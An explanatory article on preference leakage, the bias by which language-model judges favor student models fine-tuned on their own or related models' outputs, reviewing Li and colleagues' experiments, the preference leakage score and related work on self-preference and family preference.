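# Preference leakage: how language-model judges favor models trained on their outputs

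## What preference leakage is

Preference leakage is a bias in the automated evaluation of language models. A model acting as a judge scores another model's answers higher than they deserve because the other model was trained on text generated by the judge or a related model.

Preference leakage is the tendency of language-model judges to favor models trained on their outputs. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, named the problem and tested for it with two copies of Mistral-7B, a small open model. One copy was trained on answers written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the other on answers that Google's Gemini 1.5 gave to the same prompts. Because the copies started out identical, any difference between them comes from those training answers, apart from chance. Both copies then answered a public set of 805 questions,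 and GPT-4o and Gemini each judged which copy's answers were better. The copy trained on GPT-4o's answers won 55.1 percent of the comparisons when GPT-4o judged and 36.8 percent when Gemini did.

The two judges disagree about the same answers, so at least one of them is wrong. We can't tell which one, or why, from the figures alone. We also need to look at how models judge and how student models learn.

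### How a model judges

Many chatbot tasks, such as writing a travel blog post, have no answer key that a program could check responses against, and paying people to grade thousands of responses is slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was an early systematic study of using a strong language model as the judge instead. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. A model's win rate is the share of pairwise comparisons it wins, and many public rankings of models are essentially tables of win rates.

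The case for trusting language-model judges rested on their agreement with people. In one study, GPT-4's verdicts on 80 two-part questions written for it matched human experts' verdicts 85 percent of the time, excluding ties, while the experts matched one another 81 percent of the time. But a judge can agree with people on average and still favor particular models.

Some biases are easy to correct. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65 percent of the time, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude only 24 percent. The usual fix is to run the judge twice, once in each order, and count a win only when both verdicts agree. This works because experimenters control the order, but they can't swap the training history behind an answer in the same way. Zheng and colleagues noted that it is hard to rewrite a response in another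 model's style without changing its quality.

### How a student learns from a teacher

After its first round of training, a language model only continues text. In an example from the textbook chapter *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may well continue with more questions about capitals. Supervised fine-tuning turns such a model into an assistant by training it further on prompts paired with good answers, until it produces similar answers.

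People used to write those answers, but now other models write most of them. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this later stage of training, reports that synthetic answers have "largely won" because strong models write better ones than most people can supply at scale. Developers collect prompts, run them through a strong model, and fine-tune a smaller model on the prompts paired with their answers. This is what people in the field usually mean by distillation, though the word also has an older technical sense, in which the student model learns to match the teacher model's full probabilities for every possible next word.

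The mathematics helps to explain why a student picks up more than knowledge. Let $s$ be a prompt and $u_1,\dots,u_n$ the words (strictly, tokens, which may be fragments of words) of the teacher's answer. Fine-tuning adjusts the student's probabilities $p$ to make the following quantity small:

$$-\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p(u_j \mid s, u_1,\dots,u_{j-1})$$

The sum gives every token of the teacher's answer equal weight, whether the token carries a fact, opens a bulleted list or adds a polite closing line. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert derives the link to the older sense of distillation by showing that, over many sampled answers, minimizing this sum amounts to shrinking the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's distribution over texts and the student's. The training therefore pushes the student toward the teacher's style as well as its knowledge. If the same teacher later judges the student,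 the answers it evaluates are written in a style close to its own.

### The definition

Call the teacher $G$, the student $S$ and the judge $J$, and write $s_J(x,y)$ for the score that $J$ gives to answer $y$ on question $x$. On the definition of Li and colleagues, preference leakage occurs when a link between $G$ and $J$ inflates the student's score. They express this as an inequality:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim S}\,[\,s_J(x,y)\,] \;>\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim S}\,[\,s_{J'}(x,y)\,]$$

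Here $J$ is a judge related to the teacher, and $J'$ is an unrelated judge that can assess quality about as well. The student's expected score is higher from $J$ than from $J'$.

The formula compares two judges' scores for the same student's answers, so the quality of those answers can't explain a difference between the scores. If we instead kept one judge and tested whether it scores its student above other models, a higher score might only mean that the student is better. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to earlier work on judges that score themselves. It also objects that changing the judge introduces every other difference between the two judges, including leniency, and this second objection applies to the formula above.

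Suppose $J$ gives the student 8 out of 10 on average and $J'$ gives it 7, and that they also give 8 and 7, respectively, to models that were not trained on $J$'s output. Then the inequality holds without leakage, because $J$ is just a more generous judge. The inequality can also fail when there is leakage, since a harsh judge may favor its student and still score it lower than a more lenient, unrelated judge would. Read strictly, "comparable ability" is therefore not quite enough, because the two judges also need comparable standards.

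Pairwise comparison controls for a judge's generosity, because each comparison has only one win to award, but it does not control for competence. If a student gives a correct proof that $J$ can follow and $J'$ cannot, $J$ will rightly score it higher than $J'$ does. On questions beyond a weak judge's ability, its votes become closer to random, which gives undeserved wins to the model that should have lost, and that model may be the judge's own student.

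*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tests for judging errors in a related case, where judges seem to favor their own answers. The study took questions on which a judge's own answer was the inferior one and measured how readily the judge voted for it, then substituted another model's inferior answer and measured again. If the judge votes for both just as readily, the cause is error rather than favoritism. Across reruns of four earlier studies, this control removed 89.6 percent of the apparent favoritism on average, but some remained. On one multiple-choice test, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B put 65 percent probability on its own wrong answers, and 23 percentage points of that remained after the control.

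Roytburg and colleagues did not measure preference leakage, so there is no reason to assume that the same proportion holds for it. But the lesson about controls still applies, because the definition requires comparable ability without saying how to establish it. Just picking another well-known model as $J'$ does not establish it.

One remedy is to bring in people. Spiliopoulou and colleagues collected human ratings of 5,364 answers from nine models and fitted an equation that, in simplified form, reads:

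$$\text{judge's score} = \delta_j + \beta_j h + \gamma_j\,[\text{own answer}] + \lambda_j\,[\text{same family}]$$

The term $\delta_j$ captures how lenient judge $j$ is, and $\beta_j$ captures how closely its scores track the human rating $h$. Any score difference that these terms leave unexplained when the judge rates its own answer, or a sibling model's, counts as bias. The equation has no term for students, the models trained on the judge's outputs. Adding a term that applies only when the judge rates one of its students would directly estimate preference leakage, provided that the human ratings are good.

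Li and colleagues attribute the inflation to "spurious features" such as style, format and wording, which the student learns from the teacher and the judge tends to reward. But readers may disagree about which features are spurious. If GPT-4o prefers thorough answers with headings, and its student has learned to write them, some readers will share that preference and call it good judgment. Taste is easy enough to distinguish from bias in a mathematics problem, but much harder in a cover letter, where calling credit undeserved relies on what human readers would have chosen.

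### Three ways a judge can be related to a teacher

The relation in the definition is between the judge and the teacher. The student may come from a different company and share no weights with either model. Li and colleagues distinguish three forms of this relation.

In the simplest case, the judge is the same model that wrote the training data. For example, GPT-4o writes the training answers and then judges the model trained on them. The opening example is also a case where the two are the same.

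The next kind of relationship is inheritance, where one of the two models descends from the other, either because a developer fine-tuned the first to make the second or because the second trained on the first one's outputs. Either model can be the ancestor. In the tested version, a Mistral model trained on a judge's answers and then wrote training answers for a fresh copy of Mistral. The original judge scored the fresh copy, although it had written none of the answers that copy trained on.

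The last form is membership in the same model family. Models in a family are versions or sizes of one product line, and they tend to share an architecture and much of their training data. For example, GPT-4o writes the answers and GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier model in the same family, judges. The experiments with known teachers show that how closely the two models are related affects the amount of leakage.

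Some of these forms are easier to spot than others. Anyone who knows which models served as teacher and judge can tell whether they are the same, and product names usually show whether they belong to the same family. Inheritance is harder to detect because most developers do not disclose their training data, so an outsider may be unable to confirm that a judge is unrelated to the teacher.

### Self-preference, family preference and contamination

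Research on biased judges started with the simplest case, a model scoring its own work. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10 percent higher than human judges did, and Claude gave itself one 25 percent higher. GPT-3.5 did not favor itself. They drew no conclusion because they had so little data.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, took up the question a year later. They defined self-preference as a model's rating its own outputs above other texts that human annotators consider equally good. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarized 2,000 news articles, and each then chose between its own summary and one by another model or a person, with no names attached. The models tended to choose their own. Part of the argument needed no human ratings at all. If one model picks itself over a rival, and the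 rival picks itself over the first, at rates that add up to more than 100 percent, then at least one of them is wrong. (The opening example has the same structure: GPT-4o gave its student 55.1 percent, and Gemini gave its own student 63.2.)

Panickssery and colleagues also found that GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from others with 73.5 percent accuracy, and that as training made models better at recognizing their own writing, their self-preference rose too. They suspected that recognition causes the preference, but acknowledged that the correlation does not prove it.

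Later work casts some doubt on this result. When Roytburg and colleagues reran the summary comparisons with their control, GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries a little under half the time, about the rate expected by chance, and chose other models' inferior summaries even more often. The samples were small, with 59 and 104 cases for GPT-4. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews the wider dispute and concludes that most reported self-preference may come from measurement flaws, with the cause of any remainder still contested.

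In preference leakage, unlike in self-preference, the judge never reads its own text. A rule that no model may grade itself therefore eliminates self-preference but has no effect on preference leakage.

Family preference is a judge's undeserved favor toward other models in its own product line. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied it in a panel of four open model families in which no judge scored its own answers. The paper distinguishes it from preference leakage, which concerns a training pipeline rather than a fixed panel of finished models. Preference leakage also has a family form, in which the judge belongs to the same family as the teacher, but the judged model may belong to a different one.

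In practice the two can coincide. Lambert describes laboratories that train a large model for internal use and then use it to improve the models they release. So when GPT-4o favors a smaller GPT model, the cause might be shared architecture, shared data or direct teaching, and an outsider is unlikely to be able to tell which. Experiments can avoid this problem by training students from scratch on a known teacher's answers.

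Test-set contamination is less closely related to preference leakage, although Li and colleagues call preference leakage a contamination problem too. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) describes contamination in the ordinary sense, which occurs when test questions or close variants of them appear in a model's training data. The model then looks more capable than it is, and even a fair judge will score it too high because its answers to those questions really are good. New questions fix this problem but not preference leakage, because there the judge's scoring is biased and a student model keeps its teacher's style on questions that neither has seen before.

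### When the judge is a mediator

Preference leakage could affect mediators, which here means models that recommend or decide an outcome between agents acting for different parties, such as a buyer's purchasing agent and a seller's sales agent. Researchers have begun to try language models in such roles between people. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) describes a model that stands between two negotiating sides and owes duties to both. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), also about human disputes, notes that bias would keep a mediator from being a neutral facilitator. If both parties are AI agents and one was trained on the mediator's outputs, the mediator has to weigh two proposals, one of which is written in a style close to its own. A bias toward that proposal could cost the other party money, while the same bias on a leaderboard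 would move the other model down a few places.

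## Experiments with students trained on a known model's output

Li and colleagues trained their own students to be certain which model had taught each one. The two copies of Mistral-7B in the opening example were one of several pairs, and the other pairs did not all behave the same way.

### Making and testing the students

Li and colleagues began with 30,000 prompts drawn at random from UltraFeedback, a public collection that pools instructions from several older datasets. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash (a small, fast version of Gemini 1.5) and Meta's LLaMA-3.3-70B each answered every prompt. This produced three training sets with the same prompts but different answers.

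They then fine-tuned two smaller models, Mistral-7B (7 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-14B (14 billion), on each set, going through the data three times. This produced six students, three from each starting model.

Both starting models were base versions, which have not yet been trained as assistants. Mistral and Alibaba also release "instruct" versions, which already answer questions well and would have been easier to work with, but nobody outside the companies knows whose answers they were trained on. If an instruct model had already learned from GPT-4's answers, its "Gemini student" would be partly a GPT student as well. Base models may also have learned from chatbot output, since web text from these years included some. But all three students of one base model share that history, so it can't explain a difference between them.

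Li and colleagues paired the students built on each base model, which gave three pairs per base model. Both students in a pair answered every question in two public test sets, and all three teachers then compared the answers as judges. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult questions, and its model rankings closely track those from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous answers. AlpacaEval 2.0 is the set of 805 questions from the opening example, and it includes a correction that reduces the advantage of long answers. Judges can declare a tie on Arena-Hard but not on AlpacaEval, which affects the results.

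The teachers and judges are all models from 2024. Gemini 1.5 was no longer available when Li and colleagues ran some of their later tests.

### The preference leakage score

To put a number on the bias, Li and colleagues compare what two judges make of each other's students. Write $W(i,j)$ for the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$, when that student competes against the student of $j$. So $W(i,i)$ is the win rate that a student gets from its own teacher. The preference leakage score, or PLS, is

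$$\text{PLS}(i,j)=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W(i,i)-A_i}{A_i}+\frac{W(j,j)-A_j}{A_j}\right)$$

where $A_i$ is the average of the two win rates that the student of $i$ receives, one from each judge, and $A_j$ is the same average for the student of $j$. Each fraction gives the percentage by which a student does better with its own teacher than it does on average, and the score is the mean of the two fractions.

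The paper works through the opening example. GPT-4o gave its own student 55.1 percent of the wins and Gemini gave that same student 36.8 percent, for an average of 45.95. GPT-4o's figure is 9.15 points, or 19.9 percent, above that average. Gemini's student got 63.2 percent from Gemini and 44.9 percent from GPT-4o, for an average of 54.05. Gemini's figure is also 9.15 points above the average, but here that is 16.9 percent. The PLS is the mean of 19.9 and 16.9, or 18.4 percent.

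It is no accident that 9.15 turns up twice. When there are no ties, every comparison that one student loses is one that the other wins, so the second pair of win rates adds no information to the first. Let $a$ and $b$ be the win rates that judges $i$ and $j$ give to the student of $i$, and let $m$ be their mean. The other student's win rates are then $1-b$ from its own teacher and $1-a$ from the other judge, with mean $1-m$. Both numerators equal $(a-b)/2$, and the formula becomes

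$$\text{PLS}=\frac{a-b}{4}\left(\frac{1}{m}+\frac{1}{1-m}\right)=\frac{a-b}{4m(1-m)}$$

If the two students are evenly matched, $m$ is one half, the denominator is 1, and the PLS equals the gap between the two judges. In the example, the gap is 18.3 points and the PLS is 18.4 percent. When one student is much weaker than the other, the denominator shrinks and the score grows. A gap of 10 points gives a PLS of 10 percent at $m=0.5$, about 12 percent at $m=0.3$, and about 28 percent at $m=0.1$. An uneven pair can therefore have a higher PLS than an even one without any more disagreement between its judges.

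The algebra also shows what the score leaves open. Suppose that the student of $i$ deserves to win a share $d$ of its comparisons. Then

$$a-b=(a-d)+(d-b)$$

The first bracket is the undeserved credit that judge $i$ gives to its own student. The second is the undeserved credit that judge $j$ gives to *its* own student, which deserves $1-d$ and gets $1-b$. The PLS depends only on the sum, so a PLS of 18.4 percent is compatible with different amounts of favoritism from each judge. If GPT-4o's student deserved 55.1 percent of the wins, GPT-4o judged accurately and Gemini's favoritism accounts for the whole gap. If it deserved 36.8 percent, GPT-4o's favoritism accounts for the whole gap. If it deserved 60 percent, GPT-4o slightly underrated its own student, and Gemini's favoritism was larger than the gap.

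For the same reason, a PLS of zero doesn't show that both judges are fair. One judge may favor its student while the other underrates its own by the same amount.

### Results for the main pairs

The table gives the scores for all six pairs, in percent. The published Arena-Hard scores count a tie as a win for neither student. The "ties split" column shows these scores recalculated from the published win rates, with each tie counted as half a win for each student, so that the formula without ties applies.

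| Base model | Teachers, also acting as judges | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, ties split | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.7 | 17.7 | 18.4 |
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 | −1.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Mistral-7B | LLaMA-3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 13.1 | 5.9 | 19.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 37.1 | 25.6 | 18.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 | 1.0 | 8.5 | 2.3 |
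| Qwen-2.5-14B | LLaMA-3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 25.4 | 18.1 | 18.4 |

Li and colleagues note that the scores tend to be higher on Arena-Hard, and suggest that its questions are harder or cover a different mix of topics. The way they count ties is a simpler explanation. For example, when the Mistral students of LLaMA-3.3 and Gemini were compared, LLaMA-3.3 picked its own student in 14.6 percent of Arena-Hard comparisons, and Gemini picked LLaMA-3.3's student in 9.2 percent. The difference is 5.4 points, but the formula turns it into a large proportional advantage because both percentages are small. Splitting the ties lowers the average score on Arena-Hard from 17.3 percent to about 13 percent, which is also the average on AlpacaEval.

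Splitting ties between the two students can also raise a score. LLaMA-3.3 called a tie in 51.8 percent of the Arena-Hard comparisons between the Qwen students of GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3, while GPT-4o did so in 29.6 percent. This difference in tie rates obscures a moderate disagreement in the published score about which student is better. The large scores remain despite these problems, but the AlpacaEval scores are safer to quote than the Arena-Hard ones.

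In that column, every pair with Gemini scores between 18 and 20 percent, while the pairs without Gemini score close to zero. This could mean that Gemini is the biased judge.

The PLS isn't enough to settle this, but Li and colleagues had all three models judge every pair, so every pair has a judge whose output trained neither student. The raw win rates appear in figures in the first version of their paper. The next table shows the percentage of AlpacaEval wins that each judge gave to the student named first.

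| Base model | Students compared | GPT-4o judging | LLaMA-3.3 judging | Gemini 1.5 judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o's against Gemini's | 55.1 | 49.5 | 36.8 |
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o's against LLaMA's | 61.6 | 60.3 | 65.8 |
| Mistral-7B | LLaMA's against Gemini's | 43.1 | 39.5 | 22.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | GPT-4o's against Gemini's | 57.8 | 52.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | GPT-4o's against LLaMA's | 61.5 | 59.3 | 63.3 |
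| Qwen-2.5-14B | LLaMA's against Gemini's | 50.1 | 42.9 | 26.2 |

LLaMA-3.3 had no student in the comparison between GPT-4o's student and Gemini's, and its verdict fell between those of the other two judges but closer to GPT-4o's. On the Mistral students, it differed from GPT-4o by 5.6 points and from Gemini by 12.7. GPT-4o had no student in the comparison between LLaMA-3.3's student and Gemini's, and it gave LLaMA-3.3's student more wins than LLaMA-3.3 did. On this evidence, LLaMA-3.3 wasn't favoring its own student in that comparison, and Gemini accounts for the entire gap between the two models' verdicts.

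The outside judge has preferences of its own. In the second and fifth rows, the highest and lowest verdicts differ by 5.5 and 4 points, even though the PLS is close to zero. But the gaps between Gemini and the outside judge are much larger, at 13 to 24 points. Human ratings that Li and colleagues collected on 100 of the questions also show Gemini as the most biased toward its own students, followed by GPT-4o and then LLaMA-3.3.

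Runs with a fourth model show that Gemini isn't the whole story. Li and colleagues added Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and paired it with each of the original three. Averaged over the two test sets, the scores were:

| Judge pair | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4 | 11.7 |
| Gemini and Claude 3.5 | 11.8 | 14.8 |
| LLaMA-3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5 | 0.9 |

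GPT-4o's and Claude's judgments of each other's students differ by a fair amount, and this comparison doesn't involve Gemini. The scores near zero now have LLaMA-3.3 in common.

### Why some pairs show nothing

The results can't be explained simply by LLaMA-3.3 being a fair judge and the others being unfair. If GPT-4o gave its own student a fixed bonus, the bonus would also appear against LLaMA-3.3's student, even if LLaMA-3.3 were perfectly fair. But in contests between those two students, GPT-4o rated its own student lower than Gemini rated it, by 4.2 points for Mistral and 1.8 for Qwen.

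GPT-4o's preference for its own student seems to depend on the rival. It favored its student against Gemini's but not against LLaMA's. In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues suggested that GPT models already favor the way LLaMA models write, and that LLaMA's students benefit from this. As evidence, they used the human and GPT-4 verdicts that Zheng and colleagues published with MT-Bench in 2023. In those verdicts, LLaMA-2 won 79.5 percent of its comparisons with a group of other models when GPT-4 judged, and 73.6 percent when people did.

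This evidence is weak because the difference is only six points and the verdicts involve LLaMA-2 and the original GPT-4, both older than the models in the experiment. It also doesn't explain the low scores for LLaMA-3.3 and Claude, unless Claude also favors LLaMA's writing. Still, the general idea is reasonable. If two teachers write similarly, their students will too, and neither judge will have much basis for distinguishing a related student from an unrelated one. Nobody has tested this directly by measuring how similar the teachers' answers are and checking whether the PLS rises as they become less similar.

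A near-zero score for one pair of judges is weak evidence of how either judge would rate its own student against a third model's student.

### How stable the scores are

Li and colleagues ran several checks on the main results, the most formal of which was a bootstrap. They drew 500 questions at random, with repeats, from the 500 in Arena-Hard, recalculated the score, and repeated this 10,000 times. If the score almost never drops to zero, it is unlikely to be due to a lucky choice of questions. For the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, the scores were significant at the 0.1 percent level with both base models. For LLaMA-3.3 and Gemini, the score was significant at the 0.1 percent level with the Qwen students and at the 1 percent level with the Mistral students. The two scores for GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 were indistinguishable from zero.

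The bootstrap table gives the Mistral score for LLaMA-3.3 and Gemini as 7.4 percent, but the main table gives 13.1 percent for the same pair on the same questions. The paper doesn't discuss this difference. The other five scores agree to within about a point.

A bootstrap over questions also doesn't measure how much the results would change if someone trained the students again. Li and colleagues repeated the Mistral experiments three times, and the scores had a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less for every pair. They don't specify whether they retrained the students for each repeat or only reran the judging. Rerunning only the judging would be a much weaker check, since it reuses the same students.

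Changing the instructions to the judge made more of a difference. Li and colleagues rewrote the judging prompts for both test sets and ran the evaluations again. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the AlpacaEval score fell from 18.4 to 16.5 percent, and the Arena-Hard score rose from 28.7 to 38.7. The Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 rose from −1.5 to 4.5. The pairs stayed in the same order, and the LLaMA-3.3 and Gemini pair stayed clearly above zero. But since rewording a prompt moved one Arena-Hard score by ten points, a five-point difference between two such scores is weak evidence, and several of the paper's further findings depend on differences of about that size.

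The effect also appears in Chinese. Li and colleagues trained students from a newer base model, Qwen-3-8B, on Chinese answers from GPT-4o and Gemini, and tested them on Chinese versions of the two question sets. The leakage score was 12.3 percent on AlpacaEval and 51.8 percent on Arena-Hard, compared with 17.4 and 33.9 percent for English. Because leakage was higher in Chinese on Arena-Hard but higher in English on AlpacaEval, the averages of 32.1 percent for Chinese and 25.7 percent for English don't establish that leakage is worse in Chinese.

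Li and colleagues' paper offers one piece of indirect evidence about newer judges. For a later test, on rewriting the students' answers, they had to replace Gemini 1.5 with Gemini 2.0. Before any rewriting, the scores were 17.5 percent for GPT and Gemini, 2.3 percent for GPT and LLaMA, and 18.8 percent for LLaMA and Gemini, almost the same as the AlpacaEval scores with the older judge. Replication is otherwise scarce. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent sign that a 2026 Claude model favors students trained on another Claude model's text.

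### Close and distant relatives

After finding the effect where teacher and judge are the same model, Li and colleagues tested progressively weaker connections between the two. To save money, they used only one pair of students, the Mistral models trained on GPT-4o and Gemini output, so all the results in the next table come from a single comparison. The scores are again in percent.

| Link between teacher and judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
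|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7 | 18.4 | 23.6 |
| Teacher is the judge's student, same prompts | 17.8 | 20.7 | 19.3 |
| Teacher is the judge's student, new prompts | 18.3 | 26.3 | 22.3 |
| Same family, same series | 10.1 | 7.6 | 8.9 |
| Same family, older series | 3.3 | 2.2 | 2.8 |

The second and third rows show the inheritance case, in which GPT-4o and Gemini each judge a model trained on the output of their own student. One version reused the prompts from the first students' training, and the other used new prompts.

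The judge's favor weakened only slightly, on average, when a second student was trained on the first student's output. It fell from 23.6 percent to 19.3 percent with the old prompts and to 22.3 percent with new ones, and on AlpacaEval it didn't fall at all. Given how much these scores vary with the wording of a prompt, this suggests that the extra generation made little difference to the leakage. The result with new prompts also rules out the possibility that the second student merely learned the judge's own answers secondhand, because the first student had to carry the judge's habits over to questions it had not trained on.

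Anyone trying to keep a judge independent would have missed these cases if they had relied on a record that lists only a model's direct teachers. Li and colleagues did not test how the effect behaves after three or four generations, or with intermediate students from different base models.

The bias was weaker when the judge was a different model from the same family as the one that generated the training data. The average score dropped to 8.9 percent when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash as judges, and to 2.8 percent with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Li and colleagues attributed this to growing differences in architecture and training data.

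The score may also have dropped because the older models are poor judges. If both judges vote at random on a fraction $q$ of the comparisons, their win rates move toward one half and the gap between them is multiplied by $1-q$, whatever their biases. This probably explains some of the drop. But random voting alone would lower the AlpacaEval score from 18.4 to 2.2 only if the older judges guessed on nearly nine in ten comparisons, which is hard to believe even of GPT-3.5. So the weaker link probably matters as well.

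Li and colleagues don't mention training new students for the Gemini 2.0 test. If they reused the Gemini 1.5 students, then a judge from a later series in the family showed about as much leakage as the teacher, while judges from an earlier series showed almost none. That would fit with newer models learning, directly or indirectly, from their predecessors' outputs, and would also mean that "different series" is too crude a measure of distance. This is a conjecture, and testing it would require an experiment that varies the judge's version in both directions while keeping the students fixed.

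### What the student receives from the teacher

In the main experiment, the students learned by reproducing the teacher's answers. Li and colleagues also tried two other ways for a teacher to influence a student, again using Mistral students with GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers.

One was direct preference optimization, or DPO, a method that trains a model on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned Mistral on a pool of data that they describe as human-written, so that it could answer questions at all. They then sampled two responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and asked the teacher which was better. Call the preferred response $y_w$ and the other $y_l$. For a prompt $s$, DPO adjusts the student's probabilities $p$ to make this quantity small:

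$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y_w\mid s)}{p_0(y_w\mid s)}-\log\frac{p(y_l\mid s)}{p_0(y_l\mid s)}\right]\right)$$

Here $p_0$ is a frozen copy of the student from before this stage, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant $\beta$ controls how far the student can move from the frozen copy. The quantity gets smaller as the student raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other response.

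The other method was in-context learning, which leaves the student model's weights unchanged. Li and colleagues put four of the teacher's prompts and answers before each test question as examples for the student to follow.

| Method | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.7 | 18.4 | 23.6 |
| DPO | 7.7 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| In-context examples | −4.2 | −1.1 | −2.7 |

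The preference leakage score for DPO was less than a quarter of the score for fine-tuning. This is surprising at first, because DPO trains the student on the teacher's verdicts about which answers are better, and the same model later acts as judge. If preference leakage came from students learning their judge's preferences, DPO should produce a lot of it.

Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on pairs reduced the memorization of sensitive data. A more basic difference is how much the student gets from the teacher. In fine-tuning, the student is trained to reproduce hundreds of words in the teacher's own style for each prompt. In DPO, it gets a single choice between two texts that, as the paper describes the procedure, the teacher only ranked. The experiment changes both the training method and the type of data, so it doesn't show which of them lowered the score. Running DPO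 on pairs of answers that the teacher wrote itself could separate the two effects.

The in-context result is slightly negative, which would mean that each judge slightly favored the other's imitator over its own. The difference is small and was not tested for significance, so it is safer to read it as zero. Four examples were evidently too few for a base model to pick up whatever the judges respond to. These two results are encouraging for developers who use a strong model only to rank answers or supply a few examples, but they come from one pair of students and one set of judges.

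### How much of the data comes from the teacher

Real training sets usually mix data from different sources. To imitate this, Li and colleagues built sets of 30,000 examples in which the teacher's answers made up 10, 30, 50 or 70 percent. The rest was human-written data in one series and, in the other, responses that various other models had written for UltraFeedback. They trained students on each mixture and measured the PLS.

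The score rose with the teacher's share in both series, with no threshold below which leakage disappeared. Li and colleagues conclude that even a small amount of a judge's text can cause preference leakage.

Because the size of the training set was fixed, even a small share of 10 percent meant 3,000 of the teacher's answers. That may be plenty to teach a 7-billion-parameter model a style of formatting. The experiment doesn't show whether 3,000 such answers would have the same effect among three million others, or whether 10 percent of a much larger set would have a larger one. Commercial developers would want to know whether the share or the number matters, and answering that requires varying the size of the training set as well as the mixture.

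### Student size

The two versions of the paper reach opposite conclusions about how the student's size affects leakage. The first version reports higher leakage scores for the Qwen students (14 billion parameters) than for the Mistral students (7 billion), and concludes that larger models absorb more of the teacher's hidden preferences. But Mistral and Qwen differ in much more than size. The final version compares sizes within a family and finds that smaller students tend to show more leakage.

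The second comparison is the better one. These are the average scores over both test sets, in percent, with GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers and judges:

| Family | Scores, from smallest student to largest |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 | 1B: 26.8, 3B: 24.5, 8B: 23.4 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5B: 31.1, 1.5B: 30.6, 3B: 35.4, 7B: 27.2, 14B: 27.9 |
| Qwen-3 | 0.6B: 31.8, 1.7B: 30.2, 4B: 24.1, 8B: 25.7, 14B: 25.6 |

Only the LLaMA scores fall with every increase in model size. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 has the highest score in the table, above the two smaller Qwen-2.5 models, and the Qwen scores are flat from 7 billion parameters upward. Most of the variation comes from Arena-Hard. On AlpacaEval alone, the Qwen-2.5 scores range from 18.6 to 23.2 percent, with no steady trend up to 7 billion parameters.

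There is some evidence that very small students show more leakage, and no evidence that the effect goes away as students grow, at least up to 14 billion parameters. Li and colleagues suggest that small models can only learn features that recur constantly in the training data, such as formatting, while larger ones also learn the content. Small students may also give worse answers, and a judge comparing two bad answers has little besides style to choose between. Either explanation would produce the pattern, but we can't use them to predict leakage in students with hundreds of billions of parameters, which no one has tested in this way.

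The first version made a related claim, that judges rely on their own preferences when students are too evenly matched for quality to decide. Its evidence was that GPT-4o's and Gemini's students were closer in quality than LLaMA's and Gemini's, and had higher scores on average. The idea is plausible, but on AlpacaEval the scores for the two kinds of pair are practically the same, 18.4 and 18.6 against 19.8 and 18.4. The difference comes from Arena-Hard, where the treatment of ties makes the comparison harder to interpret.

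### Types of question

If judges do rely on their own preferences when quality is hard to determine, leakage should be lowest on questions with a definite answer. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the questions from both test sets into types, and calculated a preference leakage score (PLS) for each. In the first version of their paper, the scores were 7.7 percent for mathematics, 16.5 for business, 17.2 for daily life, 17.3 for science, 21.0 for writing, 23.8 for other questions and 31.4 for programming.

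The paper concludes that subjective questions produce more leakage than objective ones. But the paragraph that reports this ends with the opposite claim, that leakage tends to be "more significant in objective questions and dimensions". That sentence is almost certainly a mistake, because it contradicts the figures for mathematics, though it appears in both versions of the paper.

The intended conclusion depends on classifying programming as subjective. Li and colleagues group it with writing because a programming task can have more than one good solution. But a program also either works or doesn't, and most people would place programming closer to mathematics than to writing. If we count it as objective, the objective types have both the lowest and the highest scores, and the pattern no longer holds.

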